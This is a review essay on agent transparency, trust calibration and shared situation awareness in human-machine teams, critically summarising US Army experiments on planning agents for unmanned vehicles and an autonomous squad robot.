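# Transparency, trust and shared situation awareness in human-machine teams

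## The claim that transparency builds trust, and the terms it uses

In a human-machine team, people share a job with at least one agent, a robot or program that pursues goals and acts with some independence. The agent might be a drone that picks its own search route, a planner that recommends where to send patrol boats, or a chatbot that drafts documents alongside office staff. The operator is the person who works with, supervises or monitors the agent. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have asked for decades why operators sometimes rely on such machines too much and sometimes too little.

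One popular remedy is transparency, meaning how far a machine lets people see what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. In *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022) argue that operators who are unsure what a system can do tend to use it badly, and that both performance and their grasp of the situation may suffer. They say that if the system communicates its actions, decisions, behaviours and intentions, people and machine can develop shared awareness and shared intent, which supports trust. They add that operators in the middle of a task may lack the time or attention to absorb all this. The paper refers to building trust in one place and calibrating it in another, but these are different goals, and both differ from improving awareness.

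Several steps lie between an extra line on a screen and a better mission, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. The display shows information that bears on the operator's decisions. It may instead show clutter, or the right facts too late.
2. The operator takes the information in. A busy person may never look at it, or may misread it.
3. The operator forms an accurate picture of the agent. Someone can follow every message and still have no idea how often the agent is wrong.
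4. Trust comes to match the agent's reliability. A polished display can raise trust in a poor agent.
5. The operator accepts the agent's good advice and rejects the bad. Haste or overconfidence can spoil this even when trust is sound.
6. The team gets better results. Minutes spent reading explanations come out of some other task.

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes much the same sequence, from transparency through calibrated trust and proper use to performance. Improvement at one step is little evidence of improvement at the next. A richer display may raise trust ratings without operators understanding it, and they may understand it without making better decisions.

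### Trust, calibrated trust and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when it might fail. The standard account is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. They treat trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be worse off for it. They would class willingness as an intention, which is one step closer to action. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what the person does with the agent's advice or actions. Lee and See separate trust from reliance because other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an autopilot but not have time to engage it, or may doubt a controller but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in their own skill.

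Lee and See name three bases of trust in an agent. Performance is what the agent does and has done, including how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people use it as intended. Chen and colleagues illustrate these with an unmanned ground vehicle. Its operator should know that it is meant to detect threats along a route (purpose), whether its algorithm only monitors an area or identifies threats (process), and that it does badly in certain terrain (performance).

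People also infer one basis of trust from another, for instance by guessing at the process from the performance. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. Early on, before the agent has a track record with this operator, the operator may have only purpose to go on. Probably the best theoretical argument for transparency is that a display or a briefing can explain the agent's process and purpose before the operator has enough experience to judge its performance.

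Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is. Overtrust exceeds the agent's reliability and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and leads to disuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Trust also varies in "resolution", which is how sharply it changes when the agent's capability changes, and in "specificity", which is whether it applies to a particular function or moment or to the whole machine. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

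An invented example shows how higher trust can lead to worse decisions. An agent recommends one of two roads to an ambulance driver, and over 100 trips it is right 80 times. Its first display is a crisp satellite picture with the route in bright blue. The driver rates her trust at 6 out of 7 and accepts every recommendation, so she takes the right road 80 times. A second display adds the age of the agent's traffic reports, some of which are hours old, and her rating drops to 5. She accepts 72 of the 80 good recommendations and rejects 16 of the 20 bad ones. Since there are only two roads, each correct rejection puts her on the right one, so she takes the right road 88 times. Her correct-use rate (the share of right recommendations she accepts) has fallen from 100% to 90%, but her correct-rejection rate (the share of wrong recommendations she rejects) has risen from zero to 80%.

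Her caution helps only because the agent is wrong so often. If the agent were right 95 times in 100, the same two rates would give her about 90 good trips, compared with 95 if she always followed the agent. In real tasks, an operator can also override a wrong agent and then make a wrong choice of their own, a case that Chen and colleagues include in their table of outcomes.

Lee and See cite real cases like the satellite picture. In work on systems that point out possible targets, more realistic images raised both trust and reliance. In another study, pilots followed an aid's advice more blindly when it came with detailed pictures. Many cues that raise trust have no obvious link to what the system can do.

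Some proponents of transparency, such as Chen and colleagues, write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency." If the agent is unreliable, seeing more of it should lower trust. But a later restatement of their model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), describes how an agent that reveals when it is uncertain can gain trust despite being less reliable, because operators learn that it can recognize its limits. The two predictions are compatible if trust in an agent's warnings is separate from trust in its recommendations. Together, they make the idea hard to test with one overall trust score, since either a rise or a fall could count as success.

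### Situation awareness, alone and in teams

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. Mica Endsley, the American engineer whose definition most of the field uses, calls these the three levels of awareness. Someone supervising a drone, for example, sees that the battery is at 20% and that the wind has turned (perception), realises that the drone cannot finish its search (comprehension), and expects it to head home within five minutes (projection). The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022) cites Endsley's count of 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance, but awareness does not guarantee good performance, because a person can understand a situation and still choose badly.

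Awareness of the agent is also only part of awareness of the situation. The drone's supervisor needs to know about the survivors, the weather and the other aircraft as well. A detailed panel about the drone's reasoning could help her understand the drone but distract her from everything else, so it matters which kind of awareness an experiment measures.

Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. Team situation awareness is the degree to which each member has the awareness their own job requires. If a pilot and co-pilot both need a fact and only the co-pilot has it, the team's awareness is deficient. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which teammates have the same picture of the matters they all need to know. In a two-seat F-15E fighter, the pilot and the weapons officer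 must agree on where the target is, or they may release the weapons at the wrong moment. Sharing every other detail of their jobs would only add noise. Endsley and Jones cite research in which the better aircrews talked less, most likely because they already understood the work in the same way.

Two crew members can share the same picture of a situation and still be wrong. Both can be right, one can be right and the other wrong, or both can be wrong, either in different ways or in the same way. Endsley and Jones consider the last case the most dangerous because there is no disagreement to alert the crew. They give the example of a crew who learn of their error only when the terrain alarm sounds for a mountain they did not expect to be there.

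If a transparent agent misreads the scene but explains itself well, it may pass its mistake on to the operator, which increases shared awareness but reduces accuracy.

It is also somewhat unclear what it means to share awareness with a machine. Endsley and Jones hold that awareness exists only in a person's mind, so data inside a technical system do not count. The National Academies extend the idea to AI systems, without implying consciousness, and say that these systems need up-to-date models of the task, their human teammates and their own limits. Because people and AI systems take in different data and interpret them differently, the National Academies committee expects many mismatches. In 2022 it still listed methods for improving shared awareness between the two as a research gap. In practice, an experimenter can question the human and inspect the agent's records, so "shared" tends to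 mean that the human's answers agree with the records.

### Two models of what an agent should show

Most experiments on transparency base their displays on one of two frameworks. The broader one is by Joseph Lyons, a US Air Force psychologist. In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) objected that earlier work had mostly reduced transparency to explaining odd behaviour or stating how reliable a system was. He divides transparency into what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings (robot-to-human) and what it should convey about its understanding of the people it works with (robot-of-human). He calls the parts of each half models. The examples below are based on his, several of which involve a robot searching for disaster victims.

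| Part | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional (robot-to-human) | The robot's purpose and its general rules for dealing with people | It searches for victims, and may override an order under certain conditions |
| Task (robot-to-human) | Its current goal, progress, abilities and errors | It is hovering because it is checking a victim for signs of life |
| Analytical (robot-to-human) | How it reaches decisions | It combines satellite images with ground sensors to find emergency zones |
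| Environment (robot-to-human) | The conditions around it and how they limit it | It has climbed to avoid hostile fire, and its sensors work less well up there |
| Teamwork (robot-of-human) | Who is doing what, and how independently the robot is acting | It is flying the route; the operator decides whom to send in |
| Human state (robot-of-human) | What it has detected about the operator's workload, stress or fatigue | The operator seems overloaded, so it recommends taking on more of the work |

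In these examples, an operator who knows that the ground sensors have been compromised can take over the navigation, but only if she also knows that the robot depends on them. An operator who thinks the robot is on its way home will take its hovering for a fault. Lyons was proposing what ought to help, though, and he remarked that few studies had examined how transparency affects the performance of people and robots together.

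A year later Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, defined transparency as a method to establish shared intent and shared awareness between human and machine. Chen and colleagues likewise define it as an interface's ability to let an operator comprehend the agent. These definitions include the hoped-for result. If a display leaves people confused, one can always reply that it was not really transparent, so no experiment could count against the claim. Experimenters vary the information on the screen, and they need to find out whether that information produces awareness. Lyons and Havig accept that it may not, warning that irrelevant or excessive information can leave users more uncertain.

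The second model, which underlies most of the military experiments, is Chen and colleagues' Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Its three-part structure comes from Endsley, and much of its content comes from Lee and See's three bases. Level 1 covers the agent's goals, current state and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it expects, with their likelihood and uncertainty.

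Barber and colleagues apply the levels to a system that helps the Air Force deal with small hostile drones. An agent of that sort might put up these (invented) messages:

- **Level 1:** "Drone 4 approaching from the north. Proposed action: jam its radio link. Gunfire not authorised."
- **Level 2:** "Reason: the rules of engagement forbid gunfire above housing, and the nearest interceptor is refuelling."
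- **Level 3:** "Jamming should turn the drone back within 20 seconds. It works in 7 or 8 cases out of 10. If it fails, the drone reaches open ground in 50 seconds, where gunfire becomes authorised."

Endsley's levels and the SAT levels are easy to confuse because they share the same numbers, but Endsley's describe a person's awareness of a situation, while the SAT levels describe the information on a display. Showing an operator level 3 information does not guarantee that she can foresee anything. The SAT levels also don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues note that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning. The experiments, however, mostly add the levels in order (level 1, then 1 and 2, then all three), so a gain when all three are shown could come from the forecasts alone or from the combination.

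Level 3 is the hardest to write well. Chen and colleagues review evidence that people misread extreme probabilities and choose differently when the same odds are stated as a chance of loss instead of a chance of success. They suggest replacing bare numbers with ranges or graphics, training users, and, for military work, stating outcomes as mission success instead of possible failure. Wording alone can therefore change a decision, which is in slight tension with the aim of calibrated trust.

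The 2018 restatement extends the model to two-way transparency, in which the agent also receives the human's reasoning and priorities. For example, an operator who sees that a plan respects constraints x, y and z may know from an intelligence report that z no longer matters, and can tell the agent to drop that constraint. Without the level 2 explanation, she might never notice that the plan still follows it. This benefit is distinct from trust and arguably more useful, since it improves the plan itself.

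### How experiments measure trust, awareness and workload

The best-known trust measure is a questionnaire that comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a US Air Force report by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998). People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Five concern distrust, such as that the system is deceptive or that its actions will do harm, and the rest concern qualities such as confidence and dependability. The questionnaire is quick, and so many researchers use it that studies can be roughly compared.

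The scale's foundations are weaker than its popularity suggests. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the developers tested single words but did not report how they turned these into the sentences of the final scale. The reviewers also found that the groups of words behind the scale seem to match those for trust between humans. A bigger limitation here is that a score on this or any similar questionnaire does not show whether a person's trust is the right amount. To judge calibration, a researcher has to know how reliable the agent was, and then either check that ratings rise and fall with reliability or count what people accepted and rejected. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, observe that designers routinely treat trust as a goal even though it may not perfectly predict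 reliance.

The main objective test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter stops the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens, and asks questions such as where the second vehicle is, why it turned, and where it will be in two minutes. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's log. Because the questions can target each of Endsley's levels separately, SAGAT can show that someone perceives the situation well but predicts poorly how it will develop.

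The method has drawbacks, however. It needs a simulation that can be paused, it interrupts the work, and it treats operators as ignorant of information they would normally look up. In transparency experiments, the questions can also favor one display. If only the richer display shows the agent's predicted arrival time and a question asks for it, people with that display will do better just by having read it. Their higher scores are evidence that they took in the information, but not necessarily that they understand the agent any better. Questions whose answers appear on none of the displays would be a stronger test of understanding.

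The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, asks operators to rate themselves after the task. The ratings fall into three groups: the demands of the situation on attention (D), the attention the person had available (S), and how well they understood what was going on (U). The usual score is U − (D − S). SART is inexpensive and works outside a simulator, but it is best read as a measure of how aware people feel, because they cannot report what they failed to notice. The crew heading for the mountain, for example, would have rated themselves highly. The formula also includes something close to workload, so a score can drop because the task became busier, even if the person understood the situation just as well.

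Researchers usually measure workload, the mental effort a task demands, with the NASA Task Load Index. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration on six scales, and researchers average the ratings, sometimes after weighting them by how much each factor mattered to the person. These studies include the index because transparency can add to workload. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as a display gives people more to read, unless the agent also takes over some of the calculating. An unchanged score is welcome but ambiguous, because operators may have found the new information easy to use or may have ignored it. Researchers can tell which only from the operators' answers and choices.

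## Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles with an agent's advice

One of the clearest results in favour of transparency comes from a simulated base defence in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). College students acted as operators of six unmanned vehicles: two aircraft, two ground vehicles and two boats. ("UxV" stands for an unmanned vehicle of any kind.) For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a fallback, and the operator chose one.

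Each operator completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, 24 in all. In three of every eight, Plan B was the better choice because of information that the operator had but the agent did not, such as a change in what the commander wanted or a new intelligence report. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes four messages that arrived before each mission, only two of them relevant. The operator therefore had to notice when new information made the agent's plan the worse choice.

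The task was a simplified version of IMPACT, a US Defense Department project to let one person direct many vehicles by calling "plays". A play is a ready-made template, such as searching a route with so many aircraft and so many ground vehicles. In the full system, trained personnel can change the constraints that the agent plans around and ask it for more of its rationale. The students could only choose A or B. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, explain that the researchers cut the interface down to suit people with no experience of the work. (Barnes and Chen also worked on the experiment itself.)

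### What the screen showed

The left side of the screen showed the mission information and alerts, and the right side showed a comparison of the two plans. Only the right side changed with the level of transparency.

At SAT level 1, the lowest level, the operator saw the plans, with entries such as "A1 sector search on friendly boat", but not the agent's reasons for preferring one to the other. The middle level added those reasons in a text box and in a graphic called a sprocket, a kind of pie chart whose wedges showed how much weight the agent gave to each factor, such as the vehicles' speed, sensor coverage and capabilities.

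The highest level, which the researchers labelled SAT level 3, added forecasts and information about the agent's uncertainty. If the agent was uncertain about a vehicle's speed, the matching wedge and the vehicle's icon turned translucent, and a line of text gave the reason, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." Because this level added both kinds of information at once, the experiment cannot separate the value of the forecasts from that of the uncertainty information.

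An invented mission shows how the extra information might help. An unknown boat is heading for the shore. The agent recommends Plan A, which sends a fast drone, over Plan B, which sends a slower patrol boat with a better camera. A message has just come in that the commander wants a firm identification, however long it takes. An operator who sees only the plans has to guess why the agent recommends the drone. If she also sees the agent's reasons, she can tell that speed has the largest wedge, although the message means that speed no longer matters most. The warning about fog gives her a second reason to doubt Plan A.

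### How well operators told good plans from bad

Bhaskara reports that operators who saw the agent's reasons accepted 87% of its right recommendations and rejected 67% of its wrong ones. For operators who also saw its uncertainty, the rates were 89% and 81%. For the lowest transparency level, she reports only that adding reasons raised correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. These are almost certainly percentage points, because she reports the gains from adding uncertainty as 2% and 14%, which match the differences between the published rates. That puts the lowest level at about 76% for correct acceptance and 55% for correct rejection.

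The agent was right in five missions out of eight, so weighting the rates by those proportions gives how often operators chose the better plan overall. When the agent gave reasons, for example, they did so in (5/8 × 87%) + (3/8 × 67%), or just under 80%, of missions.

| | Bare plans | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-use rate | 76% (derived) | 87% | 89% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 55% (derived) | 67% | 81% |
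| Better plan chosen (calculated) | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| All recommendations accepted, right or wrong (calculated) | 64% | 67% | 63% |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5% of missions. When operators saw only the plans, they did only slightly better, so their own judgement added little. When the screen showed all the information, they chose the better plan in nearly seven missions out of eight.

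The last row shows that operators accepted roughly two in three recommendations at every level of transparency. Greater transparency did not make them rely on the agent more often, but it helped them judge better when to rely on it.

A higher correct-rejection rate is good evidence of calibration if the correct-use rate does not fall. A display that only makes people more willing to accept an agent's plans will raise correct use and lower correct rejection, while one that only makes them wary will do the opposite. Both rates can rise only if people get better at telling good plans from bad ones. With the bare plans, operators were 31 percentage points more likely to accept a right recommendation than a wrong one. The gap grew to 54 points with reasons and to 70 with uncertainty.

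Strictly, this is calibrated reliance. An operator who ignored the recommendation and judged both plans independently could produce the same rates without having any view of the agent. All three conditions included the agent's advice, so the study had no unaided group for comparison.

Showing the agent's reasons raised overall accuracy by 11 points, about 7 of them from people accepting more good plans and the rest from rejecting more bad ones. Showing its uncertainty added another 6 or 7 points, nearly all from rejecting more bad plans. People kept accepting the good plans, so seeing the uncertainty does not seem to have made them generally suspicious.

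Sources disagree somewhat about that second step. Bhaskara treats the rise in correct rejection from 67% to 81% as statistically significant, while Cha and colleagues write that uncertainty had a minimal effect on performance in this experiment once reasons were on the screen. Both report that uncertainty made no real difference to correct use. Each operator received only three wrong recommendations per level, so the 14-point rise amounts to about two extra correct rejections for every five operators. It's reasonable to conclude that reasons clearly helped and that uncertainty probably helped people catch bad plans.

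As with the ambulance driver's second display, the benefit shrinks as the agent improves. If the rates in the table stayed the same and the agent was right more than about 70% of the time, operators with the bare plans would do worse than someone who always accepted Plan A. The threshold would be about 84% with reasons and about 88% with uncertainty. In practice the rates would shift, because people accept more advice from an agent that is rarely wrong.

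A more serious limit is that the agent erred only when it lacked a fact that the operator had. The information supporting its plans was always accurate. Reasons ought to be most useful in this case, because the operator can compare them with what he or she knows and see what is missing. Mercado and colleagues did not test what operators do when the agent has misread the situation and explains its mistaken plan well.

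The experimenters did not measure situation awareness either. Operators may have made better choices because they understood the agent and the mission better, but the experiment did not test their understanding directly. Bhaskara makes the same criticism of most early transparency experiments, and calls for testing people's mental models of the agent as well as their decisions.

### Trust, workload and time

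Mercado and colleagues measured trust with an adapted version of the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. It had separate questions about four things an agent can do: gather information, analyse it, suggest decisions and carry them out. The researchers examined only the answers about analysing information and suggesting decisions, because the agent did only these in this task.

On the "information analysis" subscale, trust did not differ between the three levels. The researchers had expected this because the supporting information was always correct. On "decision and action selection", operators gave higher ratings at the highest level than at the lowest, and the middle level did not differ reliably from either. The article's abstract reports a broader result, that trust increased with transparency. Bhaskara also overstates the finding in her closing summary, where she writes that trust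 was higher with uncertainty than with reasons alone. Her own detailed account contradicts this. The researchers compared ratings collected after the first block of missions, when each person had used only one version of the display.

Even a large rise in trust ratings would not have shown that trust was better calibrated. The agent was right five times in eight whichever display people used, so the change in trust did not reflect a change in its reliability. An agent that flags its doubts may deserve more trust because it is safer to depend on, but the evidence for that is in which of its recommendations operators accepted and rejected.

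*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which showing operators how accurate and how uncertain the sensors were helped them classify targets but slowed them down and added to their workload. Mercado and colleagues found that extra information did not increase workload, by the operators' own ratings or by objective measures, and did not slow their decisions. The operators must have used at least some of the information, since their choices changed. But they were making one decision at a time, with about two minutes for each planning trial. For an operator with other duties, considering the agent's reasons might add to workload or slow decisions.

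### Separating uncertainty from prediction

A second experiment, led by Kimberly Stowers and first reported in 2016, used the same kind of task and the same error rate of three in eight. Its baseline was higher, because the lowest transparency level already gave the agent's reasons. The middle level added predicted outcomes, and the highest added uncertainty. This design can show the effect of adding uncertainty to the predictions.

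The researchers also redesigned the display. Cha and colleagues note that in the first experiment the pie charts sat one above the other, so operators had to compare the plans factor by factor, and that operators hardly used the map. The new screen had a map for each plan, on which faster vehicles appeared larger and an icon showed how long each vehicle would take to reach its goal. Below the maps, a chart rated both plans on the same scales for time, sensor coverage, fuel and capability. The scales ran from left to right in order of importance to the agent, and a higher circle meant a better result. A hollow circle meant the agent was unsure, and yellow text at the same height explained why.

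Operators again made their best decisions with the most information on the screen, accepting more right plans and rejecting more wrong ones than when they saw reasons alone. But the full display added both predictions and uncertainty, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Bhaskara points out that the 2016 report did not include the statistics needed to tell whether adding uncertainty improved correct use beyond the level reached with predictions. So although the experiment was meant to isolate the effect of uncertainty, it gives fairly good evidence for the full display and weaker evidence for adding uncertainty.

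Operators' trust in the agent did not match how well they made decisions in this experiment. They trusted its analysis most when it showed its uncertainty, but trusted its suggestions most when it gave predictions without uncertainty. They also rated the display with predictions as the easiest to use and the one with uncertainty as the hardest. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a separate evaluation of the interface that combined experimental testing with a focus group, similarly found that the display seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty, yet operators performed better and made more use of its key parts. A designer who relied on operators' preferences would probably have chosen the wrong display.

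In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) drew on two studies of displays based on the SAT model and concluded that trust rises with transparency only up to a point, with no further gain from showing uncertainty. In the first base-defence experiment, however, only the level that included uncertainty produced more trust than the plans alone. Operators watching a squad robot trusted it most when it gave predictions without uncertainty. The displays differed so much that none of these results should be read as the general effect of showing uncertainty.

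This time, operators took significantly longer to decide with everything on the screen than with reasons alone, though their workload did not rise. They were probably slower because they had more to read. A few extra seconds could matter when a boat is already inside the harbour, though they may not when operators are planning a patrol.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) report much the same pattern in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. At high transparency, decisions and calibration were better, workload did not increase significantly, and responses were slower. But they describe the three conditions differently, as basic information, then reasons, then uncertainty, with no separate step for predictions. This is closer to the first experiment's design. The 2016 and 2020 publications share most of their authors and concern the same base-defence task, so counting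 them as independent confirmations would be unwise.

### How the agent words its doubts

The improvement in the second experiment may have come as much from wording and layout as from the type of information. Cha and colleagues suggest that it helped to put the hollow circle next to the text explaining it, so that operators could go from one to the other without searching. The text also explained more than before. One message began "It is uncertain how long the search will take" and then stated that the agent was assuming a quick one. An operator can check such an assumption against what she knows. If she has intelligence that the missing man is hiding in dense woodland, she has good reason to reject the plan. A warning that fog might affect speed is less useful to her because it leaves out how the agent handled the fog.

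Cha and colleagues similarly conclude from Stowers's results that marking an outcome as uncertain helped even without a number, especially when the display could give the reason, such as the unknown condition of the road near the east gate. They also cite older research in which people made decisions no better, and sometimes worse, with numerical probabilities than with words such as "likely". On this evidence, an agent that specifies what is unknown may help more than one that gives its confidence as 80%, though neither base-defence experiment compared the two directly.

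Members of the same group later studied phrasing itself. In *Agent transparency in mixed-initiative multi-UxV control*, Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2023) ask how agents that help control unmanned vehicles should "speak their minds". "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the agent can take the lead in a decision. Phrasing matters more in such a team because the agent can present the same doubt as a plain fact, a suggestion or a request to decide, and each gives the operator a different idea of who should act next. The two earlier experiments could not isolate these effects because each increase in transparency also added sentences to the screen.

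## Watching a robot squad member: trust, awareness and robot errors

Unlike the base-defence experiments, a parallel US Army project measured situation awareness as well as trust. The project studied the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot designed to carry supplies for soldiers on foot and find its own way to a rally point. In three simulation experiments, reported between 2015 and 2020, people watched the robot travel with a squad, rated their trust in it and answered questions about what was going on. Trust and awareness can therefore be compared directly, but the experiments provide no evidence about reliance, because participants had no plans to choose between and no advice to accept or reject.

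### An early test with three displays

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, had 45 college students watch an icon of the robot move along a fixed route on a map. The researchers assigned them at random to three displays, 15 students to each:

- **Status only:** four icons for the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical condition and communications, each coloured green, yellow or red.
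- **Status and zones:** the same icons, plus coloured areas on the map. Red areas meant possible shelling, radio jamming or difficult ground, and green ones meant friendly fire support, clear communications or easy ground.
- **Status, zones and forecasts:** all of this, plus a second set of icons for the condition the robot expected to be in at the end of the route. Fainter zones meant that the robot was uncertain about them.

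Boyce and colleagues describe the zones as "reasoning information", and the SAT model does count environmental constraints as part of level 2. But the zones were facts about the terrain, from which a student could work out why the robot's battery or radio had suffered, and the robot was not explaining any decision.

Each student went through six scenarios and answered eight questions three times in each.

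| | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before watching | 54.6 | 57.2 | 61.5 |
| Trust after watching | 52.7 | 60.7 | 60.1 |
| Score on four questions that all three displays could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Score on why a resource had dropped | 31% | 86% | 79% |

Average trust rose only among students who saw the zones without the forecasts. Their score on an eleven-item version of the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues went up by 3.5 points, while the other two groups' averages fell by 1.9 and 1.4. If the displays made no difference, changes this uneven would still occur about 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045), which only just meets the usual 5% standard. The researchers found no significant differences when they compared the displays in pairs. The groups also started with different levels of trust. Students with the forecasts already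 rated the robot at 61.5 before watching it, and they finished within a point of the students whose trust had risen.

The other trust measures add little. In one questionnaire, students estimated how much of the time the robot would behave as wanted. Their scores followed much the same pattern, but the differences were far from significant (p = 0.68). Only at the end, students also filled in a four-part questionnaire like the one in the first base-defence experiment. Students with status icons alone gave the lowest ratings on all four parts, but Boyce and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

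Average awareness scores on the four common questions were nearly identical across the displays. A combined test found that the pattern of answers differed between displays in some way (p = 0.014), which Boyce and colleagues count as partial support for their prediction that awareness would rise with transparency. That seems generous, because students with the most information had the lowest average and no two displays differed significantly on any single question.

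The large gap is in the last row of the table, where students who could see the zones were far better at explaining why the robot had lost a resource. The researchers left this question out of the three-way comparison because the status-only display did not show the answer, and they thought it unfair to mark down the students who used it. The gap is good evidence that students read the zones, but much weaker evidence that they understood the robot better, since the other students had no way to answer.

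Few students seem to have valued the forecasts. When the researchers asked which parts of the display they had used or found useful, 11 of the 15 students who saw zones but no forecasts named the zones. Of the 15 who saw the full display, 12 named the current status icons, 3 named the zones, and nobody named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings. Boyce and colleagues suggest that these students fell back on the simplest part of the display. But they did well on the question about lost resources, so they can't have ignored the zones altogether.

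In the abstract, Boyce and colleagues report that trust rose in only one group and that the awareness questions produced no significant differences. Yet they end it by writing that the research demonstrates the potential of transparent displays "to improve Soldier trust and situation awareness." The experiment gives almost no support for the claim about awareness. Support for the claim about trust comes mainly from one of three questionnaires, and the participants were students, not soldiers. Boyce and colleagues are more careful in the discussion, where they say that with 15 people per group the work serves better as a pilot study. It should be cited as one.

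### Which display improved which kind of awareness

The next experiment, reported in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), was larger and better designed. Its 60 participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while keeping track of the robot. Each participant used all four versions of the display, in varying order, so chance differences between groups of people could not distort the comparison as they might have in the pilot.

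The robot now had decisions to explain. It weighed priorities such as saving time against saving resources, chose an action such as taking cover or going around an obstacle, and predicted what the action would cost. An invented case shows what each display would add. Fallen trees block the path, and the robot turns left into a muddy field:

1. The basic display shows where the robot is, where it is heading, what it has detected around it, what it thinks the soldiers are doing, and how much battery it has left.
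2. The display with reasons adds an icon for the robot's top priority, in this case time.
3. The display with predictions adds red blocks for the expected cost. Two blocks beside the battery mean moderate use.
4. The display with uncertainty turns the second block translucent. The robot is now sure of low battery use and thinks that moderate use is possible.

Whenever the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and the participant answered questions about the robot's status, reasoning and predicted outcomes, with one set of questions for each of Endsley's levels of awareness. Bhaskara reports the results for each level, citing a 2016 account of the work. These results match those that *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* attributes to the 2017 article, so the 2016 and 2017 publications very probably describe the same experiment and should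 be counted as one.

| Measure | Best display | Displays it significantly beat |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the robot's status | No significant difference | None |
| Understanding its reasoning | With predictions | With reasons |
| Foreseeing its future state | With predictions | Basic, and with reasons |
| Trust in the robot | With predictions | Basic, and with reasons |

Adding the robot's reasons without its predictions produced no reliable gain on any of these measures, including how well people answered questions about the robot's reasoning. They did better when the screen also showed predictions. This fits poorly with the SAT model, which pairs information about reasoning with comprehension and information about outcomes with projection.

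There are at least two possible explanations. Predictions may make reasons easier to interpret. Someone who sees that the robot puts time first and expects to use a lot of battery can tell what it is giving up and why. An icon for the robot's top priority may also have added little to the basic display, which, according to the team's description, already showed the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning.

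People may have been better at foreseeing the robot's future state only because they read the red blocks, since the questions were about predictions that only the two richest displays showed. Their better understanding of its reasoning is more interesting because the display with reasons also contained the relevant icon. Both effects were modest. The choice of display accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in awareness scores and about 10% of the variation in trust.

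Summaries of this experiment differ on what raised trust. In her executive summary, Bhaskara credits the robot's reasoning. In her results section, she credits reasoning together with predicted outcomes, which matches the team's own account. The results section is more accurate, since trust was no higher with reasoning alone than with the basic display. The abstract by Selkowitz and colleagues is also imprecise. They write that people had greater awareness and trust with higher-level displays, which could be read to mean that both rose with each level.

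The slight drop in average trust when the display added uncertainty was not significant, although Bhaskara writes at one point that trust fell. With uncertainty shown, trust was no longer reliably higher than with the simpler displays, nor was it reliably lower than with predictions alone. The same was true of awareness. Bhaskara interprets these results as a sign that too much information may overwhelm people, but participants rated their workload about the same with every display. Selkowitz and colleagues found more cognitive processing with the higher-level displays, so people may have been working harder without noticing.

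It seems at least as likely that the participants could not act on the uncertainty information. In the base-defence task, an operator who learned that the agent was unsure about the fog could reject its plan, but someone watching the squad robot could only note that the second battery block had turned translucent.

### What happened when the robot made mistakes

Neither of these experiments varied how reliable the robot was, so a rise in trust could have been justified or mistaken. *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wright, Chen and Lakhmani, 2020) varied both transparency and reliability, at two levels each. Participants again watched a simulated squad on a training course while looking out for targets.

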